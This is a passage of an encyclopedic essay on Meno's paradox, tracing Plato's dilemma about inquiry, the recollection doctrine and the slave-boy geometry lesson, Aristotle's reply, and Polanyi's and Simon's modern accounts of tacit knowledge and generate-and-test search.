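# Meno's paradox: how can one seek what one does not know?

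## The argument in Plato's Meno

Meno's paradox is an argument that nobody can inquire, where inquiry means deliberately searching for the answer to a question, as opposed to stumbling on it. It says that we have no need to seek what we already know and no way to seek what we do not know. The argument comes from the *Meno*, a dialogue that Plato wrote in about 385 BCE. Hardly any philosophers accept the conclusion, since people plainly do look for things and find them, but they disagree about what a searcher must have before the search starts. Plato answered that the soul recollects what it knew before birth. Others have proposed true belief, knowledge that its owner cannot put into words, or merely a test for telling a right answer from a wrong one. The problem also comes up in this last form for machines that search and learn.

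### The conversation

Plato set the dialogue in Athens early in 402 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*. Socrates is in his late sixties. Meno is a rich visitor of about twenty from Thessaly, in northern Greece, who has taken many of his opinions from Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking. Meno asks whether virtue can be taught. The Greek word for virtue, *aretē*, is broader than the English one and covers whatever makes a person excellent. Socrates replies that he cannot say, because he does not know at all what virtue is, and one cannot know what a thing is like without knowing what it is. He points out that someone who has no idea who Meno is does not know whether Meno is handsome.

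Meno tries to say what virtue is. He first lists different virtues for men, women, children and the old, but Socrates wants the single thing that they share. Meno then proposes the ability to rule over people, which does not fit the virtue of a child and allows for unjust rule. His last attempt is the power to get good things. He has to add that one must get them justly, but justice is only a part of virtue, so he is explaining the whole by one of its parts. Meno gives up. He compares Socrates to a torpedo fish, a ray that stuns its prey with an electric discharge, and complains that he has made many fine speeches about virtue and now cannot say a word about it. Socrates answers that he is just as numb himself, and suggests that they look for the answer together. Ebrey observes in *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) that this proposal is new, since until then one of the two had always claimed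 to have an answer, which the other examined.

Meno responds with three questions at 80d of Plato's *Meno*, paraphrased here from W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation. He first asks how Socrates will look for a thing when he knows nothing at all of its nature. He then asks which of the things he does not know Socrates will choose to search for. Finally, he asks how Socrates could tell, even if he happened to come across the thing, that it was what he had not known.

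Socrates restates Meno's point (80e) as a dilemma. A man cannot inquire about what he knows, because he has no need to. Nor can he inquire about what he does not know, because he does not know what to inquire about.

Socrates' restatement is broader than Meno's original. Meno asked how Socrates could search for virtue, and Socrates extends the problem to anyone searching for anything, adding the case of someone who already knows what they are looking for. But he drops Meno's "at all" and speaks only of not knowing. Meno's third question, about recognising the answer, also has no obvious counterpart in the dilemma.

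Some scholars think Socrates' omission of "at all" is significant. On their view, he tacitly concedes that a wholly ignorant person cannot inquire, and deals only with the easier case of someone who knows the thing in some sense. Fine (2014), in *The Possibility of Inquiry*, is not convinced. Meno himself uses the phrase in his first question and drops it in the other two, and Socrates had earlier used it and dropped it within a few lines while making a single point. The phrase looks like emphasis, so it would be unwise to rest an interpretation on its omission, which matters less than the omission of Meno's third question.

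### The dilemma and the word "know"

Written out, the dilemma needs a premise that Socrates does not state:

1. For any thing, a person either knows it or does not know it.
2. A person who knows it cannot inquire into it.
3. A person who does not know it cannot inquire into it.
4. Therefore nobody can inquire into anything.

The argument has the form "p or not-p; if p, then q; if not-p, then q; therefore q." If "know" has the same sense throughout, the argument is valid (its conclusion must be true if its premises are) and its first premise cannot be false. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject the second premise or the third.

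The second premise, that one cannot inquire into what one already knows, is a little weaker than it looks. Socrates's reason for it is that the knower has no need to inquire, but Fine remarks that people do many things they have no need to do, such as eating another ice cream. Strictly, then, Socrates has shown only that a knower's search would be pointless, not that it would be impossible. This does little to defend inquiry, because being able to search only for what we already know would be no use to us.

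The serious trouble is with "know". The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, whose diagnosis Fine discusses, noticed that "knowing what one is inquiring into" can mean two things. It can mean knowing which question one is asking, or it can mean knowing the answer. Someone who wonders what 17 times 24 comes to knows perfectly well what she is asking, and does not yet know that it is 408. The second premise is true of people who have the answer. The third is true of people who do not understand the question. No single sense of the word makes both true:

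| Sense of "know" | Premise 2 | Premise 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | False | True | Valid, but a premise is false |
| Have the answer | True | False | Valid, but a premise is false |
| Have the answer in premise 2, understand the question in premise 3 | True | True | Invalid |

The argument in the last row would be valid again if the first premise were also changed to say that everyone either has the answer or fails to understand the question. But this new premise is false, because someone can understand a question without having the answer, as in the multiplication example.

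Fine's own diagnosis is similar but uses degrees of knowledge. On her reading, the second premise requires complete knowledge of a thing, and the third requires what she calls a cognitive blank about it. Carpenter and Ganeri (2009), in *Can You Seek The Answer To This Question?*, explain the mistake by noting that the opposite of absolute ignorance is any condition better than that, down to the vaguest intimation. Most searches start somewhere between absolute ignorance and complete knowledge.

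### Looking for a friend's house

Suppose a woman wants to visit a friend who has moved. If she has the address, she already knows which house it is and has nothing left to find out on that question, so the second premise applies to her. She may still need to find out how to get there, but that is a different question.

Suppose instead that she has only a description. The house has a yellow door and stands opposite a bakery near the station. Contrary to the third premise, she can look for the house without knowing which one it is. She can go to the station, ask where the bakeries are and look across the street from each one.

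Someone looking for a friend's house is stuck if she has nothing at all to go on. The review of Fine's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews also uses this example, and notes that "nothing" must exclude even information about how one could find out. If she has the friend's telephone number, she can call and ask. If she would recognize the friend's face, she can knock on every door in town until the friend answers, which is inefficient but still a method. Ignorance deep enough to make the third premise true is rare, and a person who can put her question into words usually knows more than that.

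Meno's questions raise two separate worries. The first, which Fine calls the targeting objection, is that a person who does not know a thing has nothing to aim the search at. The second, the recognition objection, is that such a person could not tell whether they had found it.

The targeting objection fails once we separate knowing the question from knowing the answer, because understanding a question gives the searcher something to aim at. The recognition objection is harder to answer, because a description good enough to start a search may be too thin for the searcher to know when to stop. If the woman is looking for a yellow door across the street from a bakery near the station, and a second bakery there also fits that description, she may ring the wrong bell and not realize it until a stranger answers. The stranger reveals her mistake, and anybody who can multiply can test a proposed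 answer to 17 times 24, but many questions have no such check. A person can understand "what is virtue?" well enough to begin and still have no means of telling the true account from a plausible false one.

Scholars differ on whether Socrates was entitled to leave this worry out of his dilemma. Fine thinks the omission did no harm, since the same reply meets both objections: a person who is not in a cognitive blank can specify what she is after, and so has some hope of recognising it. Ebrey thinks Socrates did include the worry, because the aim of searching is to find. There would be no sense in looking for an answer that nobody could recognise, so not knowing "what he is to inquire" about covers both failures. Dominic Scott (2006), in the chapter *'Meno's paradox'*, distinguishes "Meno's challenge" from the "eristic dilemma" and treats discovery as a problem in its own right. The house example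 favours Scott on this point, since the woman with the thin description can start searching but still cannot tell when to stop.

### Why a definition is harder to find than a set of keys

Someone who has lost her keys knows what keys are and what hers look like, so she can recognize them when she sees them. Ebrey argues that Socrates has ruled out this kind of prior knowledge in his and Meno's search for what virtue is.

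Socrates wants a definition that picks out the one thing that makes all the different virtues virtues. He also holds that nobody can know what virtue is like, or know any part of it such as justice, before knowing what virtue is. But we normally recognise something unfamiliar by knowing what it is like. A visitor told to fetch "my nephew's favourite thing to play with" could have it in her hand without realising. It would help her to know that it was the shiniest object in the room, but that is a fact about what the thing is like, and Socrates's rule means that nobody can know such facts about virtue before knowing its definition. Proposing an answer is no easier than recognising one. Meno could go on for ever suggesting that virtue is putting on a hat or clapping one's hands, with no reason to expect that he was getting closer.

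In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach charged Socrates with a fallacy over this rule. Wolfsdorf, in *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge*, breaks the fallacy down into two claims: that one must be able to give a general criterion for a term before one can know that one is applying it correctly, and that it is no use trying to arrive at a term's meaning through examples. Geach thought this plainly wrong, because we know "heaps of things" without being able to define the terms we use to state them. *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy" (1998)* replies that Plato does put definitions first in the *Meno*, but that this is an innocent consequence of his theory of knowledge and not a fallacy. For Plato, knowing something requires an explanation of why it is so, and by that standard it is less surprising that people who cannot define virtue do not know who has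 it.

Fine uses the same point to answer the whole difficulty. The rule restricts what we can *know* before we have a definition, and Socrates never said that one must know something in order to inquire. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she says that Socrates and Meno can start instead from beliefs, such as that virtue is good and beneficial and that certain people and actions are virtuous. She notes in her book that scientists inquired successfully into the nature of water before they knew that it was H2O.

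Ebrey doubts that such beliefs are enough for recognition. Suppose that virtue is knowledge, and that I correctly believe that Jeff has virtue. This does not help me to see that virtue is knowledge. Correctly believing that Jeff also has knowledge does not help either, since the two might merely coincide in him. I would have to believe that he is virtuous *because* he has knowledge. But then I have a true belief together with its explanation, which is what Plato means by knowledge, and I have assumed what I was supposed to be looking for.

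This is a good argument that no single belief is enough, but it is less clear that it works against many beliefs together. The chemists had many results that one account of water's composition explained better than its rivals did, though no single observation revealed that composition. It is fair to ask whether anything similar is available for virtue, where people dispute the examples too, and Ebrey is right that pointing to true belief does not answer that question.

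Some also doubt that Meno made the mistake Fine attributes to him, which is to think that a person who lacks knowledge of something must have no thoughts about it at all. Ebrey objects that neither Meno nor Socrates believes he is in that state. Socrates, for example, says he does not know at all what virtue is, yet has plenty of thoughts about it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews adds that Meno is later surprised to hear that correct belief guides action as well as knowledge does, and wonders why people prize knowledge more highly. He would hardly have been surprised if he had not already distinguished the two.

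### Is Meno only being difficult?

Socrates calls the argument "eristic", a word for disputing in order to win, which Lamb translates as "captious". Meno has just failed three times to define virtue in front of others and has good reason to want to stop. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether he is raising an honest difficulty or making an excuse to stop trying, and holds that Socrates takes it as an excuse. Fine thinks that the word describes the argument and not Meno's motives. She follows a usage of Aristotle's, in which an argument is eristic if its premises seem plausible but are not, or if its conclusion only seems to follow. Such an argument can still deserve a long reply, and Socrates gives it one.

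Ebrey reads the word "eristic" differently, and a passage earlier in the dialogue supports his reading. There Socrates contrasts the eristic questioner with friends who want to talk something through, so the same words could be eristic from one speaker and friendly from another. On this reading, Socrates is criticizing how Meno uses the argument, which leaves open how good the argument is.

The order of the conversation makes that use clear. Meno first complained that Socrates had harmed him by leaving him unable to speak on a subject he used to speak on well. Socrates replied by offering to search for the answer with him. If they found it, Meno would be no worse off. Meno's three questions rule out this remedy, because if nobody can search, numbness is all he has got from the encounter. Ebrey concludes that the two men fundamentally disagree about whether inquiry is worth anything, and that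 Meno raises the puzzle about whether it is possible as part of that disagreement. Socrates's later remarks support this reading. He warns that Meno's argument would make them lazy. After presenting recollection, he says that he would not insist on the rest of what he has said, but would fight "in both word and deed" for the claim that we are better people if we think we should search.

In a later chapter, Ebrey, in *The Meno*, adds that the paradox suits this particular speaker. Meno is impressed by people with a reputation for wisdom and likes to get his answers from them. If searching for oneself is hopeless, listening to Gorgias is the sensible course. (How Gorgias came by his answers is a question that Meno does not raise.)

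None of this counts against the argument, since someone can use a good objection to get out of a conversation. Better evidence that the problem is real comes from outside Plato. Carpenter and Ganeri found the same dilemma in Śabara, an Indian commentator of about 400 CE, who was discussing a Sanskrit text that begins by announcing an inquiry into moral duty. Śabara writes that either it is well known what moral duty is, or it is not. If it is, nobody will desire to know it, and if it is not, still less so. Carpenter and Ganeri see no hint that he had heard of the Greek discussion, and he was neither answering Meno nor bound by Socrates's rules about definition. He replied that people already hold different views of what duty is, and that the work of inquiry is to decide between them.

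## Plato's answer and Aristotle's: what we already have before we learn

Śabara thought that people can start an inquiry from the opinions they already hold. Socrates, in his reply to Meno, appeals instead to what the soul learned before birth. He says he has heard from priests, priestesses and poets that the soul is immortal and has been born many times. It has seen everything in this world and in Hades, so it has learned everything. According to this doctrine of recollection, what we call learning is remembering (81a–e).

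Socrates adds that "all nature is akin", so a person who remembers one thing can, with courage and patience, find the rest. The doctrine depends on this premise, because someone who has forgotten nearly everything needs a way to get from what they have recollected to the rest. Socrates does not explain the kinship, but the geometry lesson that comes next suggests that it is something like one truth following from others.

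Socrates cites odd authorities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he later puts poets and prophets among the people who say true things without knowing what they are talking about. Ebrey thinks Socrates uses an esoteric source to entice Meno, who is so eager to hear more that he interrupts to ask who said it. Meno then asks Socrates to teach him that learning is recollection. Socrates has just denied that teaching exists, so he accuses Meno of trying to trap him in a contradiction and offers a demonstration instead.

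### Doubling a square

Socrates asks Meno for one of his slaves and checks only that the boy speaks Greek. Meno later confirms that the boy, who was born in his house, has never had a geometry lesson. Socrates draws a square in the sand with sides two feet long. The boy agrees that the four sides are equal and works out that the area is four square feet. Socrates then asks him how long the sides of a square with twice that area, eight square feet, would be.

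The boy thinks it obvious that the side must be twice as long. Socrates extends the lines to four feet and completes the square, which contains four copies of the original, so its area is sixteen. The boy sees that the right length must be between two feet and four, and guesses three, but three times three is nine. Socrates asks again, adding that the boy can point to the line if he would rather not calculate. The boy swears that he does not know.

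The remark about pointing helps the boy because the side of the larger square is √8 feet, or about 2.83, and no whole number or fraction exactly equals it. He could have named fractions between two and three forever without finding it.

Socrates breaks off here to tell Meno that the boy is better off now. The boy used to think he knew the answer and so would never have looked for it, but now he will be glad to look. Meno had complained that Socrates numbs people like a torpedo fish, and Socrates replies that the numbing did the boy good.

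Socrates then draws the solution. He puts four of the original squares together, which makes the sixteen-foot square again, and draws a line from corner to corner across each one. The four lines enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each line cuts a four-foot square into two halves of area 2, and the tilted square contains four of these halves, so its area is 4 × 2 = 8. Its side is the diagonal of the original square. Socrates supplies the word "diagonal", and the boy agrees that the square on the diagonal is twice the size of the original.

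### Who found the answer?

Socrates keeps telling Meno that he is only asking the boy questions and teaching him nothing. This is hard to believe at first, because most of the boy's lines are some form of "yes" and Socrates supplies the idea that solves the problem, drawing the diagonals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the questions are leading and that Socrates eventually shows the boy the answer in the form of a question.

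Before setting the problem, Socrates mentions some lines through the middle of the first square and says that they are equal too. A gloss in Sophie Grace Chappell's translation of Plato takes these to be the diagonals, in which case Socrates had already shown the answer. W. R. M. Lamb's note to Plato takes them to run between the middles of the sides. Lamb's reading fits the context better, because such lines divide the figure into four one-foot squares, and Socrates next asks for the figure's area.

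The best defence of Socrates is the way the boy treats the wrong answers. When Socrates invites him to agree that four-foot sides would give an area of eight, he agrees, but he takes it back once he has counted the squares. Later, when Socrates asks for the area of the tilted square, the boy says that he does not understand, though he could have guessed what Socrates wanted to hear. On Ebrey's reading, what matters to Socrates is that the boy judges each step for himself and takes nothing on Socrates's word.

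This defence succeeds in showing that the boy can check answers, but both of the answers he came up with himself were wrong. That limits what the lesson can prove about the search for virtue, where nobody present knows the right answer to suggest. Vlasits, in *Review of Gail Fine, The Possibility of Inquiry*, raises a related worry that Fine treats learning and inquiring as much the same thing, although a learner, unlike an inquirer, typically has a teacher who already knows the answer.

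### True belief and knowledge

Socrates claims only that the boy now has true beliefs about the theorem, not that he knows it. These beliefs have just been stirred up in him, as in a dream. If someone asked him about the same things many times and in different ways, he would end up knowing them as exactly as anyone does (85c–d).

Near the end of the dialogue (97a–98a), Socrates explains the difference between true belief and knowledge. A man who has never been to Larisa, a city in Thessaly, but has a true belief about the road will guide travellers there as well as a man who knows the way. But true beliefs do not stay, and Socrates compares them to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary craftsman, which were supposed to run away unless their owner tied them up. A true belief becomes knowledge when its owner ties it down with an account of why it is true. A confident stranger might talk the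 boy out of the diagonal by assuring him that the side is two and three-quarter feet, but would find it harder to persuade someone who could explain that each diagonal cuts a square in half.

Socrates says that this tying down *is* recollection. Yet he had told Meno to watch the boy recollecting while the boy was still getting things wrong. Ohkusa, in *The Possibility of Socratic Enquiry*, divides the lesson into four stages: the boy's first wrong answer, his realisation that he does not know, the diagonal, and the further questioning that would bring knowledge. Hugh Benson and Gregory Vlastos count only the last two as recollection. Alexander Nehamas translates Socrates's remark after the second failure as describing a point "on the track to reminiscence", which would allow that the boy had not yet begun to recollect. Ohkusa objects that Meno could hardly have noticed the boy's progress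 towards recollection before seeing any recollection, and argues that rejecting a wrong answer also takes true beliefs. The lesson supports this, since the boy gave up his first answer because he correctly believed that four times four is not twice four.

Socrates draws much larger conclusions (85c–86b). He argues that since the beliefs were the boy's own and nobody had taught him geometry in this life, the boy must have had them before he was human. He concludes that the truth is in the boy's soul at all times, and that his soul is therefore immortal. But Socrates considers only whether the boy acquired his knowledge at some earlier time or always had it. He ignores the obvious possibility that the boy had worked out the answer in the last few minutes from other things he believed. And even if the boy had the knowledge before birth, it would not follow that he will still have it after death.

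Immediately after this, Socrates says that he would fight only for the claim that we should search (Plato, *Meno* 86b–c). The lesson does support that much. Someone who did not know the answer rejected two false answers and could follow the reasons for the true one, which is enough to refute the claim that ignorant people cannot inquire.

### Is the knowledge still in the soul?

If the boy made progress by relying on his true beliefs, it is not obvious what recollection adds. Fine answers that it explains why he kept those beliefs over his false ones. He began by believing both that doubling a square's side doubles its area and that four fours are sixteen. When the two beliefs clashed, he gave up the false one, though he could have kept it and doubted his arithmetic. Fine thinks people tend to rely on their true beliefs in this way because their souls once had knowledge. As she told Marshall,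 Plato holds that we make progress in this life "only because we had knowledge in a prior life". But on her reading we lost that knowledge completely at birth, and the boy had none of it when Socrates began to question him.

Innatist readers hold that the knowledge is still there and that questioning brings it out. Their best evidence is a line at 85d, where Socrates says that the boy will come to know by taking up the knowledge "himself from himself". Fine points out that the Greek verb, *analambanein*, can mean taking something up for the first time. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that the bigger problem is the phrase "himself from himself". Fine takes it to mean that the boy works things out on his own, but Plato had plainer ways to say this and used them elsewhere. In another dialogue, the *Phaedrus*, he writes of people taking up customs from Zeus, where the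 customs are already in Zeus. Vlasits admires much of Fine's book but also finds this reading of the line forced.

At 98c–d, Socrates and Meno agree that neither knowledge nor true belief comes to people by nature, which favours Fine. An innatist can reply that Socrates and Meno mean fully developed knowledge and true belief, which everyone has to work for. On balance, the wording of 85d–86a favours the innatists.

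Dominic Scott also thinks the soul has kept its knowledge, but he uses this hidden knowledge only to explain how a search can end in discovery. He thinks ordinary beliefs are enough to start the search.

It is not clear, though, that hidden knowledge would help a searcher any more than lost knowledge would. The boy could not consult his. He felt certain that doubling a square's side doubles its area, and this certainty felt no different from a memory. He discovered his mistake by counting squares. If recollection is to explain how people recognise the right answer, they must have some way to tell a memory from a confident mistake, and Socrates does not give one. Ebrey observes that Socrates never clearly explains how recollecting makes inquiry possible at all. Most scholars agree that having once known something must help us learn it now, but they disagree about how it helps.

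People arguably also need recollection even to begin an inquiry. If inquiry, as Plato understands it, changes what people want as well as what they think, then refuting them may not be enough to start it. Socrates numbed both Meno and the boy, but only the boy was ready to go on. This can hardly be because the boy had more to recollect than his master did. Meno is persuaded to continue by *hearing about* recollection, which is different from recollecting.

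### How did the soul learn in the first place?

If all learning is recollection, then the soul's first learning was also recollection of things it had learned earlier, and so on without end. If the first learning was not recollection, then souls can learn without recollecting, and we might as well suppose that they do so now. Ebrey raises a more specific version of this problem. The soul may have learned what virtue is by seeing many cases of it over many lives, but then it is unclear how it escaped Meno's paradox on those occasions. Or it may have seen virtue itself in Hades, but then Socrates had no reason to mention the things it saw here on earth.

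One might reply that the dilemma is only about searching, and the soul in the story *saw* these things without having to search for them. But Meno also asked how anyone could recognise a thing they had come across, and a soul that met virtue in Hades without knowing what virtue was would have had that problem too.

The better reply comes from a phrase at 86a, where Socrates describes the soul as "always in a state of having learned". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if this is true, there was never a moment at which the soul learned. The regress then stops, because there is no first lesson to explain. Fine could accept this, since she takes "always" to cover the whole of the soul's existence before birth. But the story of the soul's travels can then no longer be literally true as an account of how it learned, and the doctrine no longer explains where our knowledge came from,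 since the soul never lacked it. The encyclopedia also mentions a modern view on which basic mathematical concepts are innate because of evolution. This would avoid the regress in another way, since a species can acquire a capacity that none of its members ever learned.

### Aristotle: knowing in one way and not in another

Aristotle's answer, in *Posterior Analytics*, does not rely on previous lives. He opens the work by stating that all teaching and learning by argument starts from knowledge the learner already has (71a1–b8). Sometimes the learner must already accept that something is so, and sometimes she need only understand a word, such as "triangle". For the unit in arithmetic, she must know both what the word means and that there is such a thing.

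His main example is a student who knows that the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, or 180 degrees. Her teacher shows her a figure inscribed in a semicircle, which she has never seen before. She then reasons as follows:

1. The angles of every triangle add up to two right angles.
2. This figure is a triangle.
3. Therefore the angles of this figure add up to two right angles.

She knew the first line in advance. She learns the second by looking, and grasps the third at the same moment. Aristotle says that before she saw the figure, she knew the third line in a way, because she knew it universally, of all triangles. But she did not know it without qualification, because she did not know that this triangle existed. Without that distinction, he says, we face the dilemma in the *Meno*, which he puts in terms of learning: a man will learn either nothing or what he already knows.

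Aristotle also rejects a rival solution. Suppose a man says he knows that every pair is even, and a questioner then reveals two coins hidden in his hand. The man did not know the coins existed, so it seems he did not know they were even, and therefore did not know that *every* pair is even. Some people replied that he should have claimed only that every pair *he knows of* is even. Aristotle objects that nobody proves theorems only about the pairs he knows of. The proof was about all pairs, so the man did know something that covered the coins. It is not strange for him to have known in one way what he was now learning. It would be strange only if he had already known it in the very way he was learning it.

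This refutes the claim that people cannot learn what they already know, at least when they know it only as a case of a general rule. It is compatible with Fine's view that Plato requires only true belief. She argues that Aristotle's word for the prior knowledge, *gnōsis*, covers states that Plato would have called mere true belief, and the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews finds this convincing.

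But Aristotle's student knew the general rule before she met the instance, while Meno's slave had a square in front of him and did not know the rule. He could have deduced it from simpler rules, such as that a diagonal cuts a square in half, but he would have needed to know those first. Aristotle argues in his third chapter that proofs cannot go back for ever or in a circle, so they must start from truths that we know without proof. Socrates and Meno, who want to know what virtue is, are also looking for something universal and have no wider rule to deduce it from.

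The work's last chapter, II.19, is about how people first grasp universals. Adamson, in *Posterior Analytics 2.19*, reports wide agreement that the chapter alludes to Plato, and thinks one of its problems is closely related to Meno's. Aristotle denies that knowledge of universals is in us from the start. He says that perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up an experience, and a universal settles in the soul out of experience. He compares this to a fleeing army in which one man makes a stand, then another, until the line has formed again.

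It is a good image of order coming out of many small events, but it does not explain how anyone arrives at the *right* universal. Aristotle remarks in I.5 that if the only triangles were isosceles, people would think that their angles add up to two right angles because they are isosceles. Someone who had only ever seen isosceles triangles could make the same mistake, and seeing more of them would not correct it. Bronstein (2012) argues that II.19 is meant to show only that our knowledge of first principles originates in perception, and that Aristotle explains how we reach them earlier in Book II, where he discusses the search for definitions.

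The Epicureans and the Stoics, two later Greek schools, held that inquiry needs preconceptions. These are outline notions of general kinds of things, which people acquire mostly from experience and can then apply to particular cases or develop into full definitions. Fine treats this as an answer to Meno, though the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suspects that Epicurus wanted only a standard for judging the results of an inquiry.

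## Tacit knowledge, tests for an answer, and the state of asking

People who have a preconception can put it into words, at least roughly. Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy, thought a searcher needs knowledge that nobody can put into words. He called it tacit knowledge and used Meno's paradox to argue that it must exist.

### Polanyi's argument

The argument takes up about a page of Polanyi's *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), which the blog post *more Meno* reproduces. Research starts from a problem, and Polanyi asks how anyone can see one. To see a problem, he thinks, is to have "an intimation of the coherence of hitherto not comprehended particulars". In other words, a scientist senses that some facts belong together before she knows how. The problem is good if they really do belong together, and original if nobody else can see it. Polanyi then brings in the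 paradox:

1. A searcher who can state what she is looking for already has it, so she has no problem.
2. If people could state everything they know, a searcher who could not state what she was looking for would not know it at all, and could not expect to find it.
3. So if people could state everything they know, nobody could work on a problem and solve it.
4. But people do solve problems.
5. Therefore people know some things that they cannot state.

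On Polanyi's view, a scientist knows the solution to a problem well enough to head towards it without being able to say what it is. He adds that nobody except Plato had offered a solution to Meno's paradox, but this overlooks Aristotle.

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) supports the existence of tacit knowledge with evidence that does not depend on the paradox. We can pick out a familiar face among a million and usually cannot say how. Cyclists keep their balance by steering towards the side they are falling to, in a curve whose radius depends on their speed and angle of lean. Few of them know the formula for this radius, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. In an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, people saw nonsense syllables in brief flashes and got an electric shock after certain ones. They soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared,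 but could not identify the syllables afterwards.

This is good evidence that people know things they cannot state. It is weaker evidence that they need such knowledge to inquire, since a cyclist is not looking for anything. Polanyi connects tacit knowledge to inquiry by treating discovery as a kind of learning, in which scientists reach their first hunches from clues they could not list.

Turner (1989), in *Tacit Knowledge and the Problem of Computer Modelling Cognitive Processes in Science*, discusses one of Polanyi's historical examples, the followers of Copernicus. For 140 years before Newton proved them right, they insisted that the earth really goes round the sun, and that their theory was more than a convenient way to calculate the paths of the planets. Polanyi thinks they must have been claiming a "kind of foreknowledge".

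The Copernicans could state their theory but not everything that would follow from it, and Polanyi finds their tacit knowledge in those unstated consequences. But hunches of this kind also mislead people. Kepler, who was a Copernican, was wrongly convinced that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, fix the spacing of the planets, and nothing in the conviction itself could have shown him that it was false. Polanyi describes scientific intuition as a skill for guessing "with a chance of guessing right". A guess that happens to be right is closer to what Plato called true belief than to knowledge.

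### Bradie, Simon and Goldbach's conjecture

Bradie (1974), in *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, argues that we can dissolve the paradox, as Polanyi states it, without appealing to tacit knowledge. The mistake is in Polanyi's first step, because someone can know exactly what she is looking for and still have a problem. Bradie's example is a mathematician trying to refute Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. She can say that she is looking for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, but she still has to find one. When Bradie wrote, nobody had found such a number or proved that there is none. Polanyi confuses stating the question with stating the answer, the same ambiguity that spoils Socrates's dilemma.

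Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, made Bradie's reply general in 1976. According to Simon, a person has a well-defined problem once she has a test and a generator. The test is a procedure that checks whether a candidate is a solution, and the generator is a procedure that produces candidates. A solution is whatever passes the test. For Goldbach's conjecture, the search could go like this:

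1. Generate the even numbers in order, starting from 4.
2. For each even number *n*, go through the primes *p* that are no larger than *n*/2, and check whether *n* − *p* is also prime.
3. If it is prime for some *p*, then *n* is the sum of two primes, so move on to the next even number.
4. If it is not prime for any *p*, stop, because *n* is a counterexample.

Subtracting 2 from 28 leaves 26, and subtracting 3 leaves 25, neither of which is prime. Subtracting 5 leaves 23, which is prime. So 28 = 5 + 23, which means 28 is not a counterexample, and the next number to test is 30.

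The test answers both worries that Fine found in Meno's questions. It answers the targeting objection by giving the mathematician something to aim at. It also answers the recognition objection, because there are only finitely many primes to try for each number, so she can always finish the test and will recognize a counterexample when she reaches one.

Simon's account does not guarantee that she will find one. If there is a counterexample, she will eventually reach it, because she checks every even number in turn. If there is none, she will go on forever without learning that from the search. She might then look for a proof that the conjecture is true. A proof also has a test, since mathematicians can check it line by line. It also has a generator, because one could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, though finding an interesting proof that way would take longer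 than a lifetime.

The last example shows why Simon needed to say more. In *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) divide his reply into two parts. The first is that a test and a generator are enough to pose a problem and recognise its solution. The second is that when there are too many candidates to try, the generator is guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb, which people can in principle state. Someone doing a jigsaw puzzle, for instance, starts with the edges and sorts the rest by colour instead of trying every piece against every other, and can tell a friend to do the same. Chuma and colleagues accept the first part but doubt the second, because the strongest programs built on tests and generators rely on learned judgements that nobody can put into words.

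### What Simon's reply leaves out

Bradie's single example is enough to refute Polanyi's argument, which was supposed to show that *nobody* could have a problem without tacit knowledge. But somebody had already posed the problem in Bradie's example, and Polanyi was mainly interested in how scientists come to see good problems.

A problem can have a test and a generator and still not be worth solving. For example, it is easy to generate powers of 2 and check each one for exactly a thousand sevens in a row, but there is no apparent reason to care. Polanyi held that no rules explain how scientists find a good idea for starting an inquiry, and Chuma and colleagues similarly ask who decides which problems get a test. A defender of Simon could reply that choosing a problem is itself a search, with its own test, such as whether the solution would help with other problems. This is reasonable, but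 researchers often cannot apply that test until they have the solution. When they choose a good problem before they can apply it, Polanyi's idea of an intimation describes their choice better than Simon's idea of a procedure.

People can also use some tests that they cannot state. The woman looking for her friend's house will recognise her friend's face when the door opens, although she could not write instructions that would let a stranger recognise it. Polanyi mentions medical students, who struggle for weeks to make out shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can correct them without being able to describe fully what they should see. In such cases the searcher relies on a test, as Simon argues, but cannot put it into words, as Polanyi argues, and both are right. In their search for what virtue is, Socrates and Meno may not have a reliable test of either sort.

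The search can also fail because the generator never produces the right answer. Turner repeats a story by the statistician David Freedman, in which modern statisticians travel back to Prague in 1600 and teach Kepler how to fit curves to data. Kepler fits the best possible circle to the orbit of Mars, makes a special allowance for the one observation that does not fit, and publishes. Mars actually moves in an ellipse, which he will never find by trying circles. The philosopher Clark Glymour replied that Newton's physics would have forced astronomers to think again. Turner points out that this correction would have come from outside the search. To explain the discovery, we would have to explain both how scientists search within their initial assumptions and how they revise them. He calls these further assumptions "tacit" only in the weak sense that nobody has yet included them in the model,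 though somebody might still manage to state them.

### Did Plato's boy have a test?

Turner also asks whether the boy in the *Meno* had a test for the side of the doubled square. He thinks the boy presumably did not, because otherwise he would have seen that his first answer, four feet, was wrong. But the boy did have the parts of a test. He could multiply and add, and he could see that sixteen is not eight. Socrates combined these abilities into a method for measuring the area of a square, and showed the boy how to treat the area as a number of smaller squares.

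If this is right, Socrates did teach the boy something, namely how to combine the steps.

Turner then considers that Polanyi could respond that the boy not only carried out Socrates's method but also accepted it as *valid*. Perhaps he had a tacit grasp of the right method all along and recognised it when he heard it. But a programmer could imitate this too, for example by writing a program that prefers methods resembling patterns it has met before. A programmer could even imitate recollection by giving the program every method for calculating areas, blocking most of them, and unblocking each one when a suggestion from outside matches it.

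All of these programs could give the boy's answers in the same order. Turner concludes that imitating someone's thinking does not show how they did it, and he doubts that psychological experiments could easily decide between such models. Plato's inference from the boy's answers to recollection faces the same difficulty.

### The state of asking

Bradie and Simon both discuss people who know the question but not the answer. Socrates also said that a person who *has* the answer cannot inquire, and some recent philosophers defend a version of this claim.

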